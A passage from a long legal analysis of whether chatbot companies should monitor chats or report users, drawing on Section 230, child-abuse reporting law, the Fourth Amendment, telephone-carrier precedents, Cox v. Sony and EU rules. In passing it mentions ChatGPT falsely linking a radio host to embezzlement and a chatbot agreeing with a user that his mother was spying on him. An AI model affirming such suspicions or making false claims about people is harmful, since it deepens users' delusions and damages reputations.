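A federal appeals court soon went further in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Someone had posted ads on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and had listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received a flood of abusive calls and death threats. He complained to AOL and said it was slow to remove the posts. The court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after his complaint. It reasoned that if a complaint could create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about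 and would have a reason not to screen posts themselves. The ruling let services screen posts without risking liability for doing so, but it also removed most of the legal risk of finding harmful posts and leaving them up.

Section 230 may not protect a chatbot's own words because it covers only information from "another information content provider", and anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing information counts as its provider. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website for finding roommates was not immune for a questionnaire that required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The site was immune for what users wrote in an open comments box. ChatGPT composes its replies, so OpenAI has a weaker claim to immunity than a site that merely asks questions. During a 2023 argument at the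 US Supreme Court, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect material an AI generates. A company could still claim protection for a reply that does little more than quote a website. When Character.AI asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*, it relied mainly on the First Amendment and did not raise Section 230.

Section 230 is harder to apply to a claim that a company should have called the police, because that claim concerns what the user wrote. The closest precedent is *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). A woman sued the owner of a networking site for models, alleging that it knew two men were using the site to find women to rape and did not warn her. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, since the owner could have warned users without removing or editing any posts. The court did not decide whether the owner had a duty to warn her. The owner had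 learned about the men from an outside source, whereas a chatbot company that could learn of a danger only by scanning chats has a better argument that the plaintiff is suing over how it moderates them.

A company that Section 230 protects from liability may now still have to go through a trial. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the law is a defense to liability but not an immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. If a court rejects that defense before trial, the company therefore can't appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that small services, unlike Meta, can't afford years of litigation and will take down lawful speech to avoid it. The ruling also gives OpenAI more reason to settle, because evidence about its reviewers could become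 public long before an appeals court decides whether the suit should have been allowed.

### The duty to report child abuse images

Federal law treats images of child sexual abuse differently from threats and suicidal messages. Under section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a provider that learns of an apparent violation has to notify NCMEC, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the center then alerts the police. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. But the section does not require providers to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan for" such images.

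Because searching is voluntary, the number of reports depends heavily on which companies search. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports, Google 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million, according to *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*, from the state's Attorney General's Office. Differences in how often their users shared these images can't plausibly explain why Meta made more than 100,000 times as many reports as Apple.

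OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, up 69% from 75,027 a year earlier. More users, better detection or more abuse could each explain the rise. OpenAI may report the same person or image several times, and it sends follow-up reports in the worst cases, so the figures don't show how many offenders there were. Still, OpenAI reports users to NCMEC roughly 300 times as often as it refers them to the police over threats.

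These reports are easier to make than referrals, partly because possessing the image is normally a crime in itself, so a reviewer doesn't have to predict what the user will do. Software can also recognize a known image by its digital fingerprint, or hash, whereas OpenAI couldn't use a database of known threats to judge whether a new message is serious. The law also protects providers from most lawsuits over the reports they make, so a mistaken report carries little legal risk.

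### Why the law does not require a search

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If Google scans its users' files for its own reasons and finds an illegal image, it can give the image to the police, and prosecutors can normally use it as evidence. The police generally need a warrant to open files in a private cloud account.

If the government required Google to search users' files for child abuse images, a defendant could argue that Google was acting as the government's agent. If a court agreed, the search would need a warrant or an exception to the warrant requirement. No judge could issue a warrant to scan everyone's files, because a warrant requires evidence about a particular person or place. The court might therefore exclude the images from the trial, along with anything the police found because of them, and some abusers could go free.

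The US Supreme Court has applied this reasoning to private companies. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railroads to test employees for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed tests in other cases. The court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to both kinds of test, because the government had strongly encouraged even the optional ones. It upheld the tests as a reasonable safety measure. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the court rejected a public hospital's program of testing pregnant patients for cocaine and giving the results to the police. The hospital was using the threat of arrest to get the women into treatment. A law requiring chatbot companies to search for threats and report them would look more like the hospital's program than the railroads'.

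Courts have mostly held that providers who scan voluntarily are not government agents, often noting that the law lets companies decide whether to scan. Apple raised a related question in 2026 when it tried to move a lawsuit by West Virginia from state to federal court, arguing that it acts under federal officers when it reports child abuse images. Judge Robert Chambers of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia rejected the argument in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) because merely obeying a law is not the same as doing the government's work. He noted that section 2258A "carefully avoids delegating government authority" by disclaiming any duty to search. The legal tests differ, but if Apple had won, defendants in abuse cases could have cited the ruling to argue that providers search as government agents.

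Tort suits could raise the same problem. A company that scans to avoid paying damages has its own reason for scanning, so a court would probably still treat the search as private. A search made under a court order would be harder to defend as private, especially if a state's chief law enforcement officer had asked for the order. If British Columbia or an American state won an order requiring OpenAI to search for threats, a user whom OpenAI then reported could cite the order at his criminal trial.

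The Fourth Amendment also affects whether a company's employees look at users' files. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a man's email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without an employee opening them. A government agent then opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this was an unlawful search because the agent saw more than anyone at Google had seen. Other appeals courts have disagreed, but in the western states the ruling gives a company that wants its reports to hold up in court a reason to have an employee view the files before reporting them.

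### A father whom Google reported

In August 2022 Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* reported on a San Francisco father she called Mark. In February 2021 his toddler had a painful swelling in the groin, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment. Mark's phone automatically copied the photographs to Google's servers. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google closed his account, and he lost his email, his phone number and years of family pictures. Google also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in his account, including his searches, messages and location history. They concluded that he had committed no crime, but the investigator had trouble reaching him because his email and phone no longer worked. Google refused to restore the account even after the police cleared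 him. Mark considered suing but decided it wasn't worth the $7,000 it might cost.

Google flagged these photographs with a classifier. A hash would not have flagged them, because nobody had seen them before. A classifier can find new images of abuse, and so help children whom nobody else knows about, but it also makes mistakes like this one. Google's human reviewers did not correct the mistake. Google said they had seen no rash or redness, and they did not have the nurse's message. Chat reviewers have the same difficulty whenever the explanation for an alarming message lies outside the chat.

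The police handled the report well, and Mark suffered mainly because of what Google did afterward. A company that pays nothing for a mistaken report has little reason to correct it. Requiring the company to reconsider a ban when investigators find no crime would be one inexpensive remedy.

### Apple's plan to scan photographs

On August 5, 2021, Apple announced a system for finding known child abuse images without scanning everyone's photographs on its servers. Before a photograph was uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, software called NeuralHash would compute its hash on the user's phone and compare it with a list from child safety organizations. Apple would learn about the matches only when an account reached a threshold, initially about 30 matches. An employee would then check them and report the user if the images were illegal.

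The threshold was meant to prevent false reports. Apple assumed that its software would wrongly match one photograph in a million. Someone with 10,000 photographs would then have about a 1% chance of at least one false match:

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01.

If the errors were independent, the chance of 30 false matches would be practically zero. A threshold is less useful for chats, because their errors are not independent. A novelist who writes one scene about a school shooting will probably write more, so 30 flags on her account may be hardly more alarming than one. Victims' lawyers would also be sure to mention that, under its threshold, Apple would have taken no action against a user with 29 known images.

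Within weeks, more than 90 civil liberties groups asked Apple to drop the plan. They argued that once phones could search for one kind of image, governments would demand searches for others, such as political material. Researchers soon constructed harmless pictures that had the same hash as a different picture. Apple postponed the system in September and abandoned it in December 2022. The same day it abandoned the system, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photographs, which prevents Apple from viewing them.

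Under Apple's original plan, parents could be alerted if a child under 13 viewed or sent a sexual image in its messaging app. Critics warned that this might endanger children with abusive parents or out gay children to hostile parents. Apple released the feature without the alerts, so the child saw a warning and an offer of help, but nobody else was notified. Warning only the child is an alternative to the distress alerts OpenAI sends, although it is less useful for a child who no longer wants help.

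### The suits against Apple for not scanning

Two women who were photographed being abused as children filed a proposed class action against Apple in 2024 under the names Amy and Jessica. They alleged that the images still circulated through iCloud and that Apple's failure to use available detection tools was a design defect. They sought to represent 2,680 victims and estimated damages of up to $32.8 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *躲过328亿美元天价赔偿* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

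Judge Noël Wise dismissed the suit on July 13, 2026, and barred the plaintiffs from filing it again. She reasoned that a tool that detects illegal images has to examine what users store, so a duty to install one would be a duty to moderate other people's content, which Section 230 forbids courts to impose (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*). She also held that it made no difference whether Apple knew in general that people used iCloud for such images.

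The plaintiffs relied on *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed claims to proceed that Twitter was slow to report a video it knew about and had made such material too hard for users to report. Wise found that case different because Twitter could have fixed its reporting tools without monitoring anyone. Apple also had no duty to report images it had never identified.

Wise was unhappy with the outcome and called the victims "the collateral damage of our ineffective legal landscape". She urged lawmakers to require scanning if they want it, while conceding that it would reduce the privacy of millions of people. But such a law would raise the Fourth Amendment problem. Eric Goldman, a law professor, criticizes her for saying little about encryption. He argues that forcing Apple to scan private files would create a weakness that criminals and governments could exploit. The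 plaintiffs' lawyer said they were considering an appeal.

West Virginia's suit against Apple, filed in February 2026, is still pending. The state is suing for negligence, strict product liability, public nuisance and misleading consumers, and it argues that end-to-end encryption is part of the defect because it is "a barrier to law enforcement". Judge Chambers sent the case back to state court on July 7 without ruling on the merits, and WOAY's *Federal judge rules that West Virginia's lawsuit against Apple will remain* reports that Apple has given notice of an appeal. Section 230 also applies in state courts, but a judge there does not have to follow Wise's reading of it. The claim about misleading consumers may be the safest from a Section 230 defense because it concerns Apple's own statements.

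### Wilful blindness and encryption

Apple's critics say this history shows wilful blindness. The US Supreme Court gave the usual definition in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case: the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An Apple executive wrote in an internal message that the company was the "greatest platform for distributing child porn". That is good evidence for the first requirement for iCloud as a whole, but it does not show that Apple suspected any particular user.

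The second requirement is harder to meet. Declining to search is not obviously a deliberate step, particularly when Congress has said that nobody has to. Encryption is a step, but it has another obvious purpose, which is to protect private data from thieves and foreign spies. In December 2024, American security officials advised people at risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging after Chinese hackers broke into telephone networks. Apple also made the stronger encryption optional, which would be a poor way to avoid learning about criminals.

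A court deciding whether encryption is a design defect would have to weigh its benefits against the harm. Apple designed a system to detect child abuse images and announced that it worked, which made it easier for plaintiffs to argue that a safer design was possible. Such suits may discourage companies from experimenting with safeguards in public, because a company that never tries one gives a jury less to compare. Apple can answer that it withdrew the system because the public debate revealed dangers its engineers had underestimated.

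The argument that encryption is a defect looks weaker in one respect against a chatbot company than against Apple. Apple can't influence what people do with an encrypted photograph, but a chatbot can still refuse dangerous requests and show a helpline even if nobody at the company can read the chat. Encryption would prevent only the steps that need an employee, such as calling the police. A plaintiff would therefore have to show that a careful company needs human reviewers, which is much easier to dispute than the claim that it needs a safe chatbot.

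Section 230 and section 2258A currently favor companies that do not look for abuse images. A provider must report any image it finds and can be sued for delay, but it has no such duty if it finds none. Apple scanned less than its competitors, yet Google and Meta kept scanning and making millions of reports, even though no law required them to look. Reputation and employees' horror at the images probably explain this more than liability does. People agree less about what a decent company should do about threats and suicidal messages.

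### The 2026 verdicts and Meta's settlement

Suits against social media companies avoid some of these difficulties by challenging product features rather than users' posts. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing products that had harmed a young woman, and awarded her $6 million. Neither verdict in itself required a company to check users' ages or monitor their messages.

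Other states took Meta to trial in Oakland on August 18. Eight days later, Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general, denying wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the maximum payment at $17.1 billion.

| Date | Suits, criticism and government | Company's change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | | Apple announces photo scanning |
| September 2021 | Privacy groups and researchers have objected | Apple postpones it |
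| December 2022 | | Apple abandons it and offers encryption for photographs |
| October 2023 | 42 attorneys general sue Meta | |
| September 2024 | Congress is considering a children's online safety bill | Meta introduces restricted accounts for teenagers |
| December 2024 | Amy and Jessica sue Apple | |
| March 2026 | Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles rule against Meta | |
| August 2026 | The states' trial begins | Meta agrees to time limits, age checks and an auditor |

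Apple dropped its scanning plan two years before the victims sued, so their suit can't have influenced that decision. Public criticism is the most likely cause. Meta's latest changes, by contrast, are clearly linked to litigation because they are terms of a settlement reached mid-trial. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, quoted by Bansal and Hendrix, credited "the prospect of paying real money", along with damaging evidence at the trial and a pending California bill.

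*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the settlement's main terms. Users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the limits. Meta must detect users under 18, and find and remove children under 13. It must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, which works like a duty to respond to complaints. The list includes no duty to read private messages or call the police.

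Meta's age checks will become more intrusive. Smalley's *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (2026) reports that the states had accused Meta of relying on the ages that users gave. Meta now has a year to introduce an age-assurance program run by a third party, according to MLex's *Meta agrees to implement age assurance within a year* (2026). As with OpenAI's age prediction, identifying children requires assessing adults too. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* notes that the judgment sets numerical accuracy limits and a rule on deleting data. The states, which had sued partly because Meta collected young children's data, also gave up their child-privacy claims over the data that Meta's model needs to identify under-13s and keep them out.

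According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), most of the settlement's obligations last ten years, and an independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and non-privileged records. The auditor reports to a committee of state attorneys general and publishes summaries. A similar auditor could check a chatbot company's referrals without making users' conversations public. But only the participating governments and the courts can enforce the settlement, so a teenager whom Meta wrongly locks out, or an adult who objects to an age check, gets no new right to sue.

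In an interview for Gioino's *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026), New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the settlement weaker than what his state had already secured. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the settlement does not end thousands of suits by individuals and school districts.

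The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) reports that Meta will owe about $5 billion of the payment only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar measures, including a limit of one hour per app, and the larger platforms agree to comparable payments. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. Meta has a commercial interest in saying so, but OpenAI's account of Van Rootselaar's behavior fits the same pattern. The conditional payment gives the states a financial incentive to bring in the other platforms, while the plaintiffs suing OpenAI have no comparable way to reach its competitors.

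## Telephone companies and internet providers: from common carriage to Cox v. Sony

A telephone company only connects calls, unlike Meta, which decides what appears in a teenager's feed. American courts have rarely held telephone companies liable for what their customers say, even when the companies knew about it. If courts treated chatbots the same way, AI companies would have much less legal reason to monitor their users or report them to the police.

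### The common carrier's bargain

A common carrier is a business that offers to carry people, goods or messages for anyone who pays. It has to serve everyone, and the Communications Act of 1934 forbids telephone companies to discriminate unreasonably between customers. A carrier is also not supposed to listen, and federal wiretap law bars telephone companies from randomly monitoring calls except to check service quality. In return, the carrier bears little liability for what its customers say.

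Telegraph companies were a harder case, because their clerks had to read every message to send it. In *Klein v. Western Union* (1939), a New York court gave them a qualified privilege, so a person defamed in a telegram had to prove malice or bad faith by the company. Without that privilege, the sender could sue the company for refusing or delaying a message, and the person defamed could sue it for sending one. A chatbot company faces a milder version of this problem, because users it wrongly bans or reports can rarely recover much.

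### Anderson v. New York Telephone

Donald Jackson urged listeners of his weekly radio program in Buffalo to call two telephone numbers, where a recording accused a bishop, Leroy Anderson, of fathering children by women and girls in his church. The police told Anderson they had no authority to stop the messages, so he went to the telephone company with a letter from the county's social services department, which had no record of him as an alleged father. Two managers listened to the recording, and one said he would try to get Jackson to stop, but Jackson continued the messages and added new accusations.

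Anderson sued the company for defamation. An intermediate court ordered a new trial because it thought the company had recklessly disregarded whether the messages were true. The state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, reversed in *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co.* (1974) and adopted lower-court judge Robert Witmer's dissent.

In his dissent in *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co*, Witmer argued that the company had not published the messages, any more than someone who leases out a typewriter publishes what the customer types. Even if it had, he would have given it the same privilege as telegraph companies. He wanted to spare customers "excessive monitoring" and the company the cost of investigating every complaint. He gave the example of a political party whose volunteers phone voters to criticize an official. If the official complained that the callers were lying, the company would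 have to monitor the calls, decide what was true and perhaps cut off the party's phones during a campaign.

Judge Gabrielli, who agreed with the result, pointed out that a telephone company had even less control than a firm that leases photocopiers. The telephone company had to serve the public, and its approved terms of service did not let it disconnect a customer for defamation.

Some of Witmer's reasons apply poorly to violence. He thought a defamed bishop could answer in public or sue the speaker, but neither option protects someone from being shot. Free speech law also gives much less protection to a genuine threat than to criticism of a public figure. And Anderson wanted the company to silence a customer rather than warn anyone about him.

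### Lunney v. Prodigy

In September 1994 an impostor opened Prodigy accounts in the name of Alexander Lunney, a teenage Boy Scout, and emailed a death threat to a local scoutmaster. The scoutmaster alerted the police, who accepted that Lunney had not sent it. Lunney sued Prodigy for defamation and negligence. The New York Court of Appeals ruled for the company in *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co.* (1999).

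The court compared email to a telephone call and called the provider "merely a conduit". It thought the public would be worse off if providers had to screen millions of emails to avoid liability. The impostor had also posted two vulgar messages on a bulletin board, and the court held that removing some vulgar posts did not make Prodigy responsible for the millions it let through. A New York trial judge had held nearly the opposite about Prodigy in 1995. The later decision did not rely on Section 230.

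The negligence ruling is more useful to chatbot companies than the defamation ruling. Lunney argued that Prodigy should have verified its customers' identities. The court refused to hold Prodigy responsible for countless possible wrongdoers and victims, which it called a "limitless field of liability". OpenAI could cite this against a duty to check users' ages or to recognize a banned user who returns. But Prodigy had no warning of the email before the impostor sent it, so the case does not settle what a provider must do after its employees have read a threat.

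An English court was stricter the same year. In *Godfrey v. Demon Internet*, the court considered *Anderson v New York Telephone Co* but held that an internet provider was the publisher of a forged post. The provider had left the post on its servers after the man impersonated in it complained.

### How Cox treated repeat infringers

The music industry's lawsuits have been the most thorough test of what an American internet provider must do once it knows about a customer's wrongdoing. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects providers from damages for customers' piracy if they have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers. It does not require them to monitor anyone.

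Cox Communications sold internet access to millions of American homes and businesses. Record companies hired MarkMonitor to find people sharing songs illegally and to send Cox notices with the internet addresses they were using. The Fourth Circuit's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024) describes how Cox handled the 163,148 notices it received in 2013 and 2014. Cox took no action on the first notice about a customer. It responded to later notices with warnings and then with temporary suspensions. Its official policy was to end the service after 13 notices, according to the National Law Review.

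In practice, Cox cut off 32 customers in those two years for breaking its rules on acceptable use, and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. One employee predicted that a customer would offend again but wanted to give him another chance because "he pays 317.63 a month".

Cox also refused to accept more than 600 notices a day from the record companies' trade association. At the time, courts treated knowledge of specific infringement as a basis for liability, so a provider had a legal reason to receive fewer notices. Cox may also have set the limit only because it had too few staff to handle more.

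### The $1 billion verdict and the appeal

The record companies sued Cox in 2018. Cox could not rely on the DMCA because the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already found Cox's policy on repeat infringers inadequate. In 2019 a Virginia jury found that Cox had willfully enabled the copying of more than 10,000 works, as Stohr reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. The jury awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 per work.

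The jury had found Cox liable for both vicarious and contributory infringement. Vicarious liability requires that the defendant can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious liability verdict because customers paid a flat fee whether or not they pirated music. The court upheld the contributory liability verdict, reasoning that a company can be liable for supplying a service to someone it knows is using it to infringe. The judges wrote that lending a friend a hammer is innocent unless you know he will use it to break into a cash machine. They ordered a new trial on damages.

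Cox had also argued that notices of a customer's past piracy did not prove it knew the customer would pirate again. The judges refused to consider this argument because Cox had not raised it in the trial court. A chatbot company would make the same argument about a flagged message, and its argument would be stronger. Someone who has shared ten songs will probably share another, whereas most people who write about violence never commit any.

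### The Supreme Court's decision

The US Supreme Court heard the case on December 1, 2025, and ruled 9–0 for Cox on March 25, 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) quotes the main holding, that a provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement."

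A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

- **Inducement:** the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, such as advertising its service as a way to get pirated music.
- **Tailoring:** the service has no substantial or commercially significant use except infringement.

Cox had done neither, and knowing that some customers would infringe was not enough to make it liable. Thomas reasoned that the Copyright Act does not mention liability for other people's infringement, and that Congress usually says so when it wants to impose such liability. He therefore declined to go beyond the Court's precedents, which included a 1984 ruling that protected Sony when it sold video recorders. Sony argued that the DMCA's protection would be pointless if providers had no duty to cut off infringers. Thomas answered that the DMCA only creates defenses, so failing to qualify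 for one does not make a provider liable. He also noted that Cox had discouraged piracy with warnings, suspensions and terminations, though there were few terminations.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have left room for liability for aiding and abetting. She gave the example of a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone. As the American Law Institute explains, that person could be liable even without wanting the shooting to happen. Cox did not have such knowledge, because a notice identified an account and not the person using it. The infringer could be anyone in a household, a hospital or a university dormitory.

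Sotomayor warned that providers no longer face a realistic risk of liability "regardless of what they know about their users' activity". Under the majority's rule, a provider could serve even a customer who announced that he planned to pirate music. Cotropia and Gibson (2026) accept this in *Getting Online Copyright Right* but point out that the local power company could also serve that customer.

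After the ruling, Cox no longer has a reason to limit the notices it accepts, since knowledge alone cannot make it liable, but it also has little legal reason to act on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that Congress could watch whether providers stop following the DMCA. Ochoa expects companies that store users' files to keep following it, because they can still face other kinds of copyright claims.

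### How far the ruling reaches

*Cox* is a copyright decision, so it can guide a negligence case only by analogy. The majority reasoned from a statute's silence, whereas judges developed negligence law themselves, and it does not require intent. Knowledge also matters more in negligence, although it does not create a duty by itself.

Even within intellectual property law, the Supreme Court has not applied a single rule. Ochoa points to its 1982 trademark decision, which makes a supplier liable for continuing to serve someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. In *Cox*, a copyright case, the Court rejected a rule close to that one.

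AI companies will still cite the decision. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, the law professor Ronald Mann (2026) imagines it playing a part in disputes over "errant AI actors". Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) warns that an AI company could still be liable in copyright cases if it promoted infringing uses or built tools specifically for unauthorized copying.

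For claims about violence, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is a closer precedent. The family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal antiterrorism law for letting the Islamic State use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies, noting that the family had identified no duty in tort law to cut off customers who use a communication service for illicit ends. The ruling helps OpenAI against the claim that it aided and abetted the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but it helps less against the negligence claim, because Judge Corley still has to decide whether tort law imposes a duty.

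### Four differences between chatbots and carriers

| Question | New York Telephone | Cox | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it write part of the conversation? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it examine content as a matter of course? | No, but managers listened after a complaint | No, outsiders sent notices | Yes, by software, with some human review |
| May it choose its customers? | No, with narrow exceptions | Largely | Yes |
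| Would cutting off service remove the danger? | It would end the recordings on that line | It would end piracy on that connection | Often not |

The most important difference between a carrier and a chatbot is that the chatbot writes part of the conversation. Gabrielli thought a company published a message only if it had a direct hand in spreading it, and a typewriter doesn't suggest what to write. OpenAI made a similar argument when the radio host Mark Walters sued it for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024), the company described ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool". A Georgia judge refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024, though OpenAI won it the next year on other grounds. The description fits when a user is polishing a cover letter, but it fits poorly when someone asks whether his mother is spying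 on him and the chatbot agrees that she is. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan says AI models can work as "speakers, tools, and agents", and the carrier cases cover only tools.

OpenAI routinely scans chats, so it is more like a telegraph company than a telephone company. Witmer worried that liability would force a telephone company to start monitoring, but OpenAI already does. It can still object that a duty would make it read more chats and keep them longer. That objection is weak in Jane Doe's suit, because she says she told OpenAI about her stalker herself. According to the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, she named him and explained that he was using ChatGPT to write clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. She also alleges that OpenAI had earlier deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, Bloomberg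 Government reported. Cox could tell which account was involved but not who was using it, whereas Doe named the man. If her allegations are true, even Sotomayor's reason for excusing Cox would not excuse OpenAI.

A company can be free to choose its customers and still avoid liability for what they do. Prodigy and Cox could both close accounts, and both won. In January 2025 a federal appeals court also held that internet providers are not common carriers under the Communications Act. Courts seem to have protected these companies mainly because they were passive. But OpenAI cannot argue, as New York Telephone could, that its terms of service required it to keep serving a customer.

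Cutting off service would have stopped the wrong the plaintiffs alleged in *Anderson* and at least interrupted the one in *Cox*. It would also have been harsh in *Cox*, because a whole family could lose internet access over one teenager's downloads. Banning a chatbot user affects one person and harms that person less, but it may not prevent violence, as OpenAI's ban of the Tumbler Ridge shooter showed, so the families there also argue that OpenAI should have called the police. *Cox* has little bearing on this claim, because it was about ending a service, and a company can warn someone without doing that.

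### Should the law treat chatbots as carriers?

The best argument for applying the carrier's bargain to chatbots is privacy. Many people talk to a chatbot as they might talk to a friend on the phone late at night, and a company that could be liable for what it learns from those conversations has a reason to monitor them more closely. The bargain would remove that reason and much of the company's right to monitor. A duty to serve would also protect users from losing their accounts over one alarming sentence. Witmer's example of the political campaign supports this, since OpenAI is hardly better at judging who is dangerous than a telephone company is at judging who is lying.

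But carrier status would add little protection if OpenAI merely received a threat and stayed silent, which is where the argument for that status is strongest. OpenAI can already rely there on the general rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger. It needs more help with claims about ChatGPT's replies, but carriers' immunity has never covered words the carrier wrote itself.

The duty to serve everyone would also suit chatbots poorly, because a chatbot should refuse to help plan an attack, while a telephone company should connect a call without asking what the callers plan to discuss. If a chatbot had to answer every customer's requests, the company might have to give up some of its most useful safeguards, including those that work without an employee reading conversations. Legislators could write an exception for dangerous requests, but the company would then have to examine what users ask,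 which the bargain was meant to prevent. A service that ran its model on hardware its own staff could not access would be more like a telephone company, although the model would still write the replies.

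## Laws that require reporting or limit liability

Legislators can set a company's duty in advance, whereas courts decide what it owed case by case, after someone has been hurt. Legislators can also protect a company from liability when it reports a user in good faith, or give a wrongly reported user a remedy. The European Union already has a reporting duty that may cover chatbots, and California and New York regulate how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Canada's Parliament is considering a bill that the government introduced four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

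### The EU's duty to report threats to life

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires hosting services of every size to tell the authorities promptly if they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty applies whether the crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen.

This is a lower threshold than the "credible and imminent planning" OpenAI looked for in June 2025, because Article 18 does not require the crime to be imminent. If a similar rule had applied in Canada, the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI had to report Van Rootselaar as soon as its reviewers suspected she was likely to attack someone. But Article 18 covers only crimes, so it does not require a report about a user who threatens to kill only himself.

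Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty on services to monitor what users store or to look for illegal activity. The Act's preamble states that Article 18 gives services no legal basis for profiling users to find possible criminals. A service may still search voluntarily, and under Article 7 it does not lose its protection from liability for users' content just because it searches in good faith. This protection solves the problem Prodigy faced, but a service that chooses not to search will rarely become aware of anything it has to report.

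It is unclear whether Article 18 covers chatbots. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 18 applies only to hosting, which the Act defines as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT keeps a user's messages so that the user can return to them, which fits the definition fairly well. A company could argue that it stores the messages only as part of generating answers, and that the answers are not information provided by the user. Treating ChatGPT's web search as a search engine under the Act wouldn't settle whether ChatGPT also counts as hosting.

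I would expect a court to be more willing to apply the duty to saved chats than to temporary ones.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Each member state has to write it into national law. The directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles for Europe a question that OpenAI is disputing in San Francisco. The preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. Judge Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia* between defects in an app and the ideas it expresses, so European lawyers may have the same argument about a chatbot's replies.

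A claimant must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which many European courts have rarely done. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company's liability is not reduced because someone else's act contributed to the injury, which would help the victims of a shooting.

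The company has to disclose only evidence it has. A family could therefore obtain a chatbot company's flags if the company had kept them, which gives companies another reason to keep fewer.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. According to its preamble, a violation of privacy does not by itself create liability under the directive. A user whose chats a company wrongly disclosed would have to sue under data protection law instead, and prove both a breach and some damage. The directive therefore makes it easier to sue over a death, but not over a mistaken report.

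The directive is also little help to plaintiffs who argue that employees should have called the police, unless a court accepts that the lack of an alert system is a product defect. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

### California's and New York's companion-chatbot laws

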